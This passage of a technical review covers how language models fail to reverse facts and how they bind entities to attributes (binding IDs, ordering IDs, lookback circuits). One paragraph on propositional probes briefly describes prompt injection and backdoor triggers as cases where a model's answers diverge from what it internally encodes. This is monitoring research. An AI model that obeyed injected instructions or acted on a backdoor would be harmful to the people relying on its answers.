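Models can also fail to reverse a fact in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2 gave a wrong name a much higher probability than the correct one when it had to reverse a father–son relation stated in the prompt. The near-perfect results for GPT-3 therefore do not extend to every model and prompt.

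### How recent models do

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could reproduce each fact when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. They then compared direct questions, where the entity in the question appears before the answer in the source text, with reverse questions, where the answer appears first.

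Of the facts it could reproduce, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. All but one of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2.

These gaps are much smaller than those of 2023, but they don't show that newer models have learned to reverse facts, because many of the facts probably appear in both orders in the training text. When researchers control the order, models trained in the standard way still fail to reverse facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned in the usual way, had near-zero reversal accuracy for facts it had seen in only one direction.

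Calderon and colleagues also asked their questions in multiple-choice form, and no model did worse on the reverse questions. They conclude that models have the link in both directions but cannot always recall the answer. A simpler explanation is that the options let a model use the direction in which it learned the fact. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can start from Oasis and recall the venue. Reasoning may help in a similar way, since a model can generate a name and then check it in the forward direction.

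### Learning reversal without names

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) asked whether transformers are incapable of learning reversal or whether something about ordinary text prevents it. They replaced names with a separate vector for each entity and relation, which the model learned in training, so "Tom Smith" was a single unit with no spelling.

Researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial facts with six pairs of inverse relations. For one group of entities, the training data contained every fact in both directions, so the models could learn which relations are inverses. For a second group, it contained each fact in only one direction, chosen at random, and the researchers tested the models on the other direction.

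The models learned to reverse the facts, with mean reciprocal ranks from 0.81 to 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Even one-layer models did well, and scores generally rose with the number of entities in the first group. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Wang and Sun report the best test score from any point in training. However, when they gave each entity a two-token name and trained on ordinary next-token prediction, accuracy was 0.0% whatever the model's depth.

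The model probably succeeds because it uses the same vector for an entity as subject and as answer. The logit for Mary Stone is then e · h, where e is her vector and h is the vector the model computes from "Tom Smith" and "wife". Training raises this logit partly by moving e towards h, which puts information about Tom Smith into Mary Stone's vector. The model can learn how to use that information because it has seen some facts in both directions.

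When a model learns to predict a name, the target is a token such as "Mary", which appears in many people's names. Changing the output vector for "Mary" does not give the vector at the end of "Mary Stone" any specific information about her husband.

### Different vectors for subjects and answers

Wang and Sun propose two causes of the failure with names and call the first inconsistency. When Mary Stone is the subject, the model forms her vector in the lower layers, at the last token of her name. When she is the answer, the upper layers form a prediction of her name at a position before the name begins. Ordinary training doesn't require these two representations to match. If they don't, the model has no single representation of Mary Stone that connects what it learned in each role.

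Wang and Sun contrast this with a person who reads about the city that held the 2024 Olympics and, separately, about the centre of the French Revolution. The two descriptions bring different contexts to mind, but both lead the person to the same concept of Paris. The hub-and-spoke theory of human memory centres on this kind of shared concept. The search for entity cells in language models could not test for shared concepts of this kind, because it covered entities only as subjects.

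### How learning about one entity changes another

The other proposed cause is entanglement, in which learning about one entity also changes the vectors of others with overlapping names. Consider Tom Smith and Tom Jones at the last MLP layer that helps turn a name into an entity vector. Let αᵢ and βᵢ be the activations of neuron i for the two names, and let vᵢ be the vector that the neuron writes. Ignoring the rest of the residual stream, the two entity vectors are

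a = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σᵢ βᵢvᵢ

Let L be the training loss, which measures the model's error. Because both entities use the same vᵢ, each of these vectors receives a gradient from both:

∂L/∂vᵢ = αᵢ ∂L/∂a + βᵢ ∂L/∂b

A training step of size η changes vᵢ by −η ∂L/∂vᵢ. If the activations stay the same, Tom Smith's vector changes by the sum of αᵢ times each of these changes:

Δa = −η Σᵢ αᵢ(αᵢ ∂L/∂a + βᵢ ∂L/∂b) = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

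The last term is the interference. It depends on α·β, which measures how much the activations for the two names overlap.

Suppose there are three neurons, with α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), so that only the middle one responds to both names. Then ‖α‖² = 2 and α·β = 1, which gives

Δa = −2η ∂L/∂a − η ∂L/∂b

The gradient for Tom Jones therefore enters Tom Smith's update at half the weight of Tom Smith's own gradient. If reducing the loss requires a to move in the direction (1, 0) and b in the direction (0, 1), a step with η = 0.1 moves a by (0.2, 0.1), about 27 degrees away from (1, 0). If b instead has to move by (−2, 0), the two terms cancel and a does not move. Tom Smith's vector also changes in a step that contains only facts about Tom Jones. With no shared neurons, α·β would be zero and Tom Jones's gradient would not affect Tom Smith's vector.

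The derivation covers one layer and treats the activations as fixed, although lower layers change them during training. Wang and Sun expect the distortions to accumulate over several layers. Interference also affects facts in the forward direction, but training can correct those errors because it keeps presenting the same facts. Training can't do this for a fact that never appears in reverse, which may be why interference matters more in the reverse direction.

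### An architecture that restores reversal

Wang and Sun tested the two causes by making targeted changes to the model. To remove the inconsistency, they used a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts vectors instead of tokens. Its recognition layers turn each name into a vector. Its semantic layers take the vectors for "Tom Smith" and "wife" and predict the vector that the recognition layers produce for "Mary Stone". Training pulls the prediction towards that vector, which the model also uses when Mary Stone is the subject, and away from the vectors of other concepts in the same batch.

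This was enough for the model to reverse facts that it had seen in only one direction, but deeper models did worse. The scores in this table are averages over three training runs, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

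The decline with depth fits the entanglement account, but deeper networks can also be harder to train for other reasons. Varying the overlap between names tests the account more directly. Each name had a first and a last token, and in the runs above ten entities shared each token. As Wang and Sun increased this number, performance fell consistently, and with 20 entities per token some deeper models scored almost zero.

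Making the network wider, which should leave more room to separate names, helped only a little. Replacing the last recognition layer with a memory layer helped much more. A memory layer has very many hidden units but uses only a few at a time, so here each distinct name in effect gets its own vector. Parameter count alone does not explain the improvement, because a recognition module of two wide transformer layers had nearly as many parameters (61.1 million, against 61.4 million with the memory layer). Adding memory layers to a standard transformer without JEPA did not enable it to reverse facts, so separating the names helped only once an entity had the same representation as subject and as answer.

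The design solves the problem partly because it has information about entities built in. Wang and Sun had to specify where entity representations would be, and they built the memory layer on the assumption that each name belongs to one entity and each entity has one name. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" would get separate vectors, so a model could pass the reversal test and still fail to connect two names for one person.

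The artificial facts were also simpler than those a language model has to handle. All the relations were one-to-one, whereas many people were born in Paris. The names had exactly two tokens, and their overlaps followed a fixed pattern. Wang and Sun did not compare the two representations of an entity inside a large pretrained model, or test whether their architecture can still learn to write ordinary text. Their experiments show that inconsistency and entanglement can prevent reversal in small models, but not how much each contributes to the failure in a model such as GPT-4.

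### Training objective and word order

A competing explanation is that the training objective causes the failure. Next-token prediction trains the model to predict Mary Stone from Tom Smith, but not Tom Smith from Mary Stone, unless another sentence presents the fact in that order. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two objectives that also train the model in the missing direction. The first was masked language modelling, in which a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The second was next-token prediction on text where a copy of the fact with some words hidden came before the complete sentence.

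On facts about invented celebrities, BERT-Large reached 86% reversal accuracy with masked language modelling, and Gemma 3 4B reached 45% with the method that uses hidden copies. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers hid other words but never the entity that the reverse question would ask for, so the models needed training in predicting that entity. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a new fine-tuning objective raised Llama's accuracy on one reversal task by about 70 percentage points, and concludes that the training objective is one cause of the reversal failure.

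Lack of training in predicting the missing entity cannot be the only cause of the failure. Wang and Sun's models with one vector per concept were never trained on the reverse of the test facts, yet they recovered it. Such training seems to be necessary when a model learns from names in the usual way, but not for transformers in general.

Changing the data can have the same effect as changing the objective. The controlled study *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. The models had learned which relations were inverses, so the paper attributes the reversal curse to a bias towards the order seen in training.

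Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping strings such as names intact in the reversed version. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that even training on the whole internet would not remove the problem, because a great many facts appear rarely and may never appear in the opposite order.

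Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got partial reversal without adding any reversed facts. They added statements that link an entity to itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". A simplified version of their theory, with one couple, shows why this could help. Let the columns of a matrix stand for Alice and Bob in the question, and the rows for Alice and Bob as the answer. The fact that Alice's husband is Bob requires a 1 in the first column of the second row. With that fact alone, the matrix is

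[0, x], [1, 0]

where x is the weight that leads from Bob back to Alice. Under the theory's assumptions, training favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this equals

√(sum of squared entries + 2 |determinant|)

Here it comes to 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. The identity statements require a 1 in each of the two remaining places:

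[1, x], [1, 1]

The norm is now √5 (about 2.24) when x = 0, but 2 when x = 1. The model therefore learns the reverse link, which makes the matrix simpler.

This approach raised reversal accuracy from zero to about 50% in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 100 invented couples. It worked only when Ma and colleagues replaced "The name of Alice is Alice" with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". They also repeated the forward facts several times. The model learned that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both have the name Bob, and could then apply the fact about Alice's husband's wife to Bob. This fits Wang and Sun's claim that the difficulty lies in connecting two representations of one entity. Accuracy also varied with name length, from nearly 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token names.

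A model that answers in both directions may still store the fact twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the MLP activations that their successful models used for a fact and for its reverse. The activations were far apart, and a linear probe given the difference between two activations could not reliably tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from a fact and some other fact. This suggests that the models stored the two directions separately, but the activations would differ somewhat anyway because they lead to different answers, and the test could not rule out a non-linear connection.

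### Forward and backward recall in people

Berglund and colleagues note that people find some sequences, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards. They cite research in which changing the visual and spatial features of study material affected backward recall but not forward recall, so the two directions may depend on partly different processes. But reciting a list backwards is a different task from recalling a relation between people, such as who someone's husband is.

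Experiments with word pairs are a closer comparison. In *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)*, Chartier and Fagot (2022) summarise studies from the 1950s and 1960s in which people learned pairs in the order A–B. When shown B, they could often recall A, and the untrained B–A link also affected how they learned new pairs. Psychologists have debated whether the two directions are equally strong. Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested people on 30 related and 30 unrelated word pairs and found that symmetry depended on whether the words were already related in meaning.

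Some apparent symmetry in people may come from accidentally practicing both directions or from seeing the two items at once. In *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training* (Navarro and Wasserman, 2025), participants had no explicit training on the reverse pairs, and in one experiment a one-second delay separated the two items. Participants still showed robust evidence of having learned the reverse association.

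People can therefore have a directional bias without the near-total failure that Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3. The comparison is inexact because a person can hold both items in mind and rehearse them in either order while learning. A model that learns a fact by next-token prediction gets this practice only if its training text presents the fact in both orders.

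## How attributes are bound to entities within a text

The reversal curse mostly does not affect facts stated in the prompt, because the model can copy the answer from the text. But when the text describes two or more things of the same kind, the model has to track which attributes belong to which entity in order to copy the right answer. This is called the binding problem. For example, given "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand.", the model's activations have to link Alice to France and Bob to Thailand.

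A model could link France to Alice by writing Alice's identity into the vector at "France". It could also give the vectors at "Alice" and "France" a shared label that has no meaning except to link them. Feng and Steinhardt found that LLaMA-30B uses such labels in most of the tasks they tried.

### Binding IDs

In their account, the model in effect numbers the pairs in a text, so that Alice and France share the number 0, and Bob and Thailand share the number 1. The vector at each name is a sum of two parts:

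Γ(e, k) = f(e) + b(k)

Here e is the entity, k is the number of its pair, f(e) represents the entity and b(k) is the binding ID. Attributes follow the same formula with their own versions of f and b, so the ID vectors at "Alice" and "France" can differ. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with the same k as Bob.

If this is right, the vector at "France" contains no information specific to Alice, and replacing it should change only one fact. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. They ran LLaMA-30B on two texts with different people and countries, then copied the vectors at single words, at every layer, from one text to the other. They kept all other vectors from the text fixed, so the swap could not affect them indirectly.

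Suppose the second text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. If the vector for "Italy" replaces the one for "France", the model should answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. The results fitted this prediction. When the researchers copied both Carol and Italy, the model linked the two correctly, and questions about Alice produced roughly equal probabilities for all the candidate answers. To move a person, they had to copy the vector at the next token as well as the one at the name, because both carry the ID.

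The formula also does not include a word's position in the text. LLaMA models apply position information inside each attention step and do not store it in the residual stream, so an experimenter can change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt moved the vectors for the two people past each other until they had swapped positions. The model's answers hardly changed, though they would have switched if it matched people to countries by position. Moving the countries had a small effect that favoured whichever country appeared later, regardless of which person the question was about, so it looks like a general preference for recent text.

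### Swapping the ID vectors

These tests move whole vectors. To change only the ID, Feng and Steinhardt needed an estimate of b(0) and b(1). They could not observe either one alone, but the formula gives the difference, because for any country a

Γ(a, 1) − Γ(a, 0) = b(1) − b(0)

They estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracting it from the vector at "Thailand" should make the two countries exchange IDs. The same method works for the people.

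The next table shows the IDs after each swap and the model's accuracy on questions about the first and second person. An answer counts as correct if it fits the original text.

| IDs swapped | Alice | Bob | France | Thailand | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
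| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The scoring compares only the two answers in the text, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. Swapping only the countries or only the people brings accuracy close to zero, which means the model almost always gives Bob's city for Alice and Alice's for Bob. Swapping both restores the original pairs. This result is the hardest to explain in another way, because if the edits merely damaged the vectors, two edits should do more damage than one. Adding random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

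The altered bindings also support further reasoning. In one task for LLaMA-65B, the question stated which colour the resident of each city liked, then asked for one person's favourite colour. The model had to infer the person's country, then its capital, then the colour. Accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people. Swapping one set of IDs lowered it to between 0.24 and 0.28, and swapping both restored it to 0.71 and 0.77.

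The IDs are not tied to a particular sentence pattern. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs from texts about three people and inserted ID vectors estimated from other kinds of text. Vectors from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave an accuracy of 0.87, almost the same as vectors from the original kind of text (0.88). Vectors from descriptions of coloured shapes gave 0.71, and random vectors gave 0.31, about as accurate as guessing. The swaps worked in both the LLaMA and Pythia families, and better in larger models.

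In LLaMA-13B, mixtures of known ID vectors also worked as IDs, as long as the vectors given to the two entity-attribute pairs were far enough apart. When the vectors were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%. The IDs therefore seem to occupy a continuous space, which could become crowded when a text lists many entities.

### A task with direct binding

One of the tasks gave a different result. The prompt listed two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review, and the model had to give the letter of the option that matched the review. LLaMA-30B could not do this, so Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu-13B, a model further trained to follow instructions.

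Feng and Steinhardt took a second prompt with the letters exchanged, "A: Negative" and "C: Positive". Copying only the vectors at the ends of the two options from this prompt into the first almost completely switched the model's answers to the letters of the second prompt. Binding IDs don't explain this result, because "Negative" belongs to the first pair in both prompts, so its vector should have the same binding ID in each and copying it should make no difference. The vectors must have contained the letters themselves, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. Both the task and the model differ from those in the main experiments, so either could be responsible for the change of method.

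### Order of mention as the signal

Binding IDs must differ from one pair to the next, but the swaps do not show how they differ. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) traced the difference to the order in which a text mentions its entities. Each of their texts put seven objects in seven boxes. One text, for example, started with coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and ended with "Box Z contains the". They recorded the vector at the box's letter in the final phrase of each text and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

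In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one of these directions sorted the boxes by order of mention, whatever their letters. Dai and colleagues call the position along it an ordering ID. To test whether the model uses it, they edited the layer 8 vector for the first box:

x\* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

B projects the vector x into the space of the leading components, v is the size of a step along the order direction, β is the number of steps and α is a strength that they set to 3. In one text, the boxes held coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, in that order. The model's answers for the first box changed as follows:

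| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The model repeated the map and skipped the coat, probably because each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size can stay inside one range or jump over another. Averaged over 1,000 texts for each of six relations, an object's logit rose most when the number of steps roughly matched its place in the list.

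The term Bx also magnifies whatever the vector already had in that space, so the edit does more than shift the box along the list. When Dai and colleagues instead added only the average difference between, for example, fourth-mentioned and first-mentioned boxes, the answers changed in much the same way.

To separate order of mention from token position, the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" in front of the list, which shifts every token in the list but keeps the order. A box's value along the direction correlated strongly with its place in the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. The researchers also repeated a fixed statement about another box so that, for example, the second box in one text stood at the same token position as the third box in another. The direction still separated these boxes by order.

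Feng and Steinhardt could exchange the positions of two people without affecting the answers, even though order determines binding, because they moved vectors that the model had already computed. Each vector already contained its mark for "first" or "second" and kept it in its new position. The model presumably needs position information while it processes the text, to work out which entity came first. It does not need the positions again when it matches an entity with its attribute.

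The model also encodes the order of boxes and objects when the text does not connect them. Dai and colleagues rewrote their texts so that the boxes and objects were unrelated, with, for example, an apple in one place and Box E somewhere else. The order values of the first object and the first box, the second object and the second box, and so on were still strongly correlated. In other texts a box held several objects, so an object's place in the order could differ from that of its box. Objects still tended to be closer along the direction to their own box than to others, so the direction does carry some information about which things belong together.

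Qwen1.5, Pythia and Llama-3-8B have similar order directions. All of this evidence comes from the vector in the final phrase, after the list has ended, so it does not show how the model marks each box when it is first mentioned or which components use that mark.

An ordering ID carries much less information than a representation of an entity. Alice and Carol get the same ID if each comes first in a different text, and Alice gets a different ID if she comes second. The ID can keep Alice's facts separate from Bob's within a text, but her identity has to come from the rest of the vector.

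### A circuit for finding what is in a box

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that use such marks. They gave Llama-7B lists like "The book is in Box D, the apple is in Box G", again with seven boxes, followed by "Box G contains the". They used path patching, a version of activation patching that tests the connections between components, to find the attention heads that matter for the answer.

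The circuit has four groups of heads. The group names are from conference slides on the same work by Bau, Rott Shaham and colleagues.

1. At "G" in the list, "structure reader" heads collect information from the phrase about the apple.
2. At "G" in the final phrase, "position detector" heads attend to the earlier "G" and copy information about its position.
3. At the last token, "position transmitter" heads attend to "G" in the final phrase and pass this information on.
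4. Also at the last token, "value fetcher" heads use the position in their queries. They attend to "apple" and copy it, which raises its logit.

Prakash and colleagues tested what information each group of heads carries by changing either the position of the correct object or the object itself. The detectors and transmitters carried the position, and the value fetchers carried the object. The model therefore locates the correct object before copying it. The structure readers responded to neither change, so their exact role is unclear.

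The position in this circuit is probably the order of mention. Dai and colleagues found an order direction in FLoat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, and the same circuit performs most of the binding in that model.

The circuit has 75 heads out of 55,296 (about 0.14%), apparently counting each head once for every token position. On their own, these heads matched the whole model's accuracy of 66%, a modest score for Llama-7B, while random sets of heads scored zero. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions trained further on arithmetic, reached 82%, and the same 75 heads on their own reached 73% in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B.

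The extra training seems to have strengthened the existing mechanism. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of Goat-7B's or FLoat-7B's value fetchers into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the level of the model the outputs came from. Copying the outputs of the position transmitters also clearly improved accuracy.

### Lookbacks

The box circuit finds an answer by matching information at the end of the text with information stored earlier. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general pattern called the lookback. At an earlier token, the model stores a reference, called the address, and the information that a later question may need, called the payload. At a later token, it stores another copy of the reference, called the pointer. An attention head at the later token forms a query from the pointer. The query matches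 the key formed from the address, and the head then copies the payload.

An induction head also retrieves earlier information by matching, but it relies on the same token occurring twice. In a lookback, the model copies a reference from one source to two places, then matches the copies to retrieve the payload.

Prakash and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and short stories about what people believe. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The correct answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if the question is what Bob believes it contains. The prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" when a character doesn't know.

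In the proposed mechanism, the model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID that marks it as the first or second of its kind. It then answers the question about Carla in two lookbacks:

| | Address, stored at "coffee" | Payload, stored at "coffee" | Pointer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | second character, second container | second drink | second character, second container |
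| Answer lookback | second drink | the word "coffee" | second drink |

The payload of the binding lookback becomes the pointer of the answer lookback. So for several layers, the last token should contain "second drink" but no information about which drink that is.

To test this, the researchers ran the model on another story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. The correct answer there was "tea", which the story mentioned first. They then copied the vector at the last token from this run into the run on the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it in layers 34 to 52, the model consistently gave the drink that came first in the original story, here "beer".

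This result is strong evidence for the mechanism. "Beer" was the wrong answer in the original story and did not appear in the other one, so the copied vector could not have supplied the word. The vector must have supplied the instruction to take the first drink, which the model applied to the original story.

Prakash and colleagues used other swaps to locate the earlier steps. They reversed the order of the story's two sentences, then replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" in the original with those at the same words in the reversed version. Because the words matched, only their ordering information differed. In layers 33 to 38, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", as expected if the addresses and payloads are at the drink words.

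They also swapped the ordering IDs at the characters and containers. The swap changed the model's answer in layers 20 to 34 when they held the vectors at the drinks fixed. It had little effect when they let the model recompute those vectors, because the pointer and the address both came from the swapped IDs and still matched. Similarly, when Feng and Steinhardt swapped the IDs of both the people and the countries, their model kept its original answers.

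Model families may differ in how they divide the matching between queries and keys. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which examines texts whose bindings change, reports that the binding signal is clear in both the queries and keys of Gemma models but is mainly in the keys of Llama models.

Another kind of lookback occurs when the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, so he should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues started from a story in which he could not see her and inserted vectors from one in which he could. Replacing the vectors at the sentence about who can see whom changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink when done in layers 10 to 23. Replacing those at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither replacement worked alone but the two together did,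 as would happen if replacing only one set left the pointer and address mismatched. The payload is uncertain, though it may be Carla's ordering ID, which would let the model use what it has stored about her actions.

The interventions used only stories that the model had answered correctly, each with two characters, so they can show that it distinguishes the first character from the second, but not how it would handle more characters. Prakash and colleagues also analysed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which were among the few models to score above 80% both with and without the statements about who could see whom. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% without these statements and 31% with them, so smaller models may not have the mechanism in the same form. In a separate set of more varied stories about beliefs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had an answer pointer in nearly the same layers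 (33 to 51). Prakash and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence, because those stories did not allow all the same tests.

### Reading statements from activations

If the vectors for an entity and its attribute carry matching marks, a researcher should be able to read the pairs directly from the vectors. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) built a method for this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Given a text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, their probes first identify the people and occupations at individual tokens. The method then compares these tokens within a "binding subspace", where "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist". It outputs statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse), or LivesIn(Bob, Thailand) for a text that says where Bob lives.

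The probes were trained on simple template sentences but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations with the same content, so they are less likely to depend on a particular phrasing. The tests were in a closed world, where the researchers fixed the possible relations and properties in advance. An ordinary document could contain relations for which there is no probe.

Feng and colleagues also looked at three situations in which a model's answers do not fit the text. In a prompt injection, the text contains instructions meant to divert the model from its task. In a backdoor attack, someone has trained the model to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. In the third, gender bias distorts the answer, for example if a model assumes that the nurse must be a woman. In all three, the statements the probes decoded remained faithful to the text.

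A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that binding has failed. The model may have linked Greg to "nurse" correctly and made the error later, when it turned that information into an answer. Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. This caution is especially important here, because in these cases the information was present and the model's answer contradicted it.

The probes assemble the decoded statements from information at many separate tokens. The model may never combine all this information in one vector, even when the statements look like a complete internal picture of the situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that when a text moves objects between boxes, Llama-3.1-70B does not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes at the last token.

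## Finding one entity in a long list

The evidence that models bind entities by order of mention comes from short lists. Most experiments used two or three entities, and the experiments with boxes used seven. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". It found that order of mention is reliable near the beginning and end of a long list but not in the middle, where models depend more on two other cues.

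### Three ways to retrieve an entity

Suppose the fourth group in a list is "Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. A model could find the answer in three ways:

- Positional retrieval uses the group's place in the list. The model works out that Tim is in the fourth group, then fetches the drink from the fourth group.
- Lexical retrieval uses the word in the question. The model looks for the group that contains "Tim" and fetches the drink from there.
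- Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer to the answer itself. The model obtains a pointer that leads to "tea" and follows it to that word in the list.

The reflexive route exists because a pointer to "tea" is not always enough to find the answer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer is "Tim", which comes before "tea" in the list. The vector at "Tim" therefore can't contain anything about tea, and a search for "tea" can't find a match there.

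Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model solves this problem in three steps. At "tea" in the list, attention copies a pointer that came from "Tim". At "tea" in the question, attention finds the earlier "tea" and copies the pointer again. The pointer then passes to the last token, where attention follows it back to "Tim" and copies the name. The model could also answer this question by positional retrieval, so the reflexive route matters most where the positional cue is weak.

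The results of blocking attention fit this account. When the answer came first in its group, the researchers stopped the question's word from attending to the same word in the list and to the token after it. Blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later, the model could use the lexical route, which needs only the word in the question, and accuracy stayed at 90% even when that word could not attend to any entity in the list at any layer.

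### Separating the routes

In ordinary text, all three routes lead to the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which each route would give a different answer after activation patching:

| | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second group | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third group | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
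| Fourth group | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the counterfactual text and saved the vector at the last token, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. They then inserted this vector into the run on the original text. If the vector carries "second group", the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original. If it carries "Ann", the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should find that word in Pete's group and answer "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean the inserted vector had no effect.

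The last test doesn't show whether the vector contains a pointer to the answer or the answer itself, because "pie" is the correct answer to the counterfactual question. The researchers therefore changed the counterfactual text so that Ann loves cod, which does not appear in the original text. If the vector contained the answer, the model should output "cod". It did not, which is consistent with the vector holding a pointer that matches nothing in the original text. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model did output "cod", so it can output an item that is missing from the text.

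### Lists of 20 groups

The study uses ten binding tasks and nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tests all nine models on two of the tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and only Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten.

With 20 groups, the positional cue almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers matched none of the three routes but clustered around the position the cue indicated. The model seems to represent the positions of middle groups only approximately, so it often picks a neighbour.

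The strength of the other two cues depended on where the answer came within its group. In "John performed rock music on the piano", the model relied mostly on the reflexive cue to retrieve "John", mostly on the lexical cue to retrieve "piano", and on both to retrieve "rock".

The pattern was similar in all nine models. It became stronger as lists grew from 3 to 20 groups, and probes became less accurate at reading a middle group's position from the activations. Longer lists are also longer texts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler to match the length of a 20-group list. The padding made little difference, which suggests that the number of entities weakens the positional cue more than the length of the text does.

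### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three cues in a causal model, a simplified account of the computation that predicts what the language model will do after an intervention. It gives the candidate answer in group i a score:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σₚ²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive cues point to. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive cues each support exactly one group. N is a bell curve centred on p, which spreads the positional support over nearby groups. Its width depends on the place in the list:

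σₚ = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups. The researchers fitted α, β, γ and the weights w to the language model's behaviour.

The positional cue fails in the middle of the list because the curve is wider there. If σ is 0.5, the curve's height is 0.80 at the correct group and 0.11 at its neighbours. If σ is 2, the heights are 0.20 and 0.18, so the cue hardly distinguishes the correct group from its neighbours.

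To fit the formula, they ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 possible combinations of p, l and r, and averaged the language model's probabilities for the 20 candidates. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and kept half of the rest for testing. This table shows how closely different versions matched Gemma-2-2B on the task about musicians, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no overlap:

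| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
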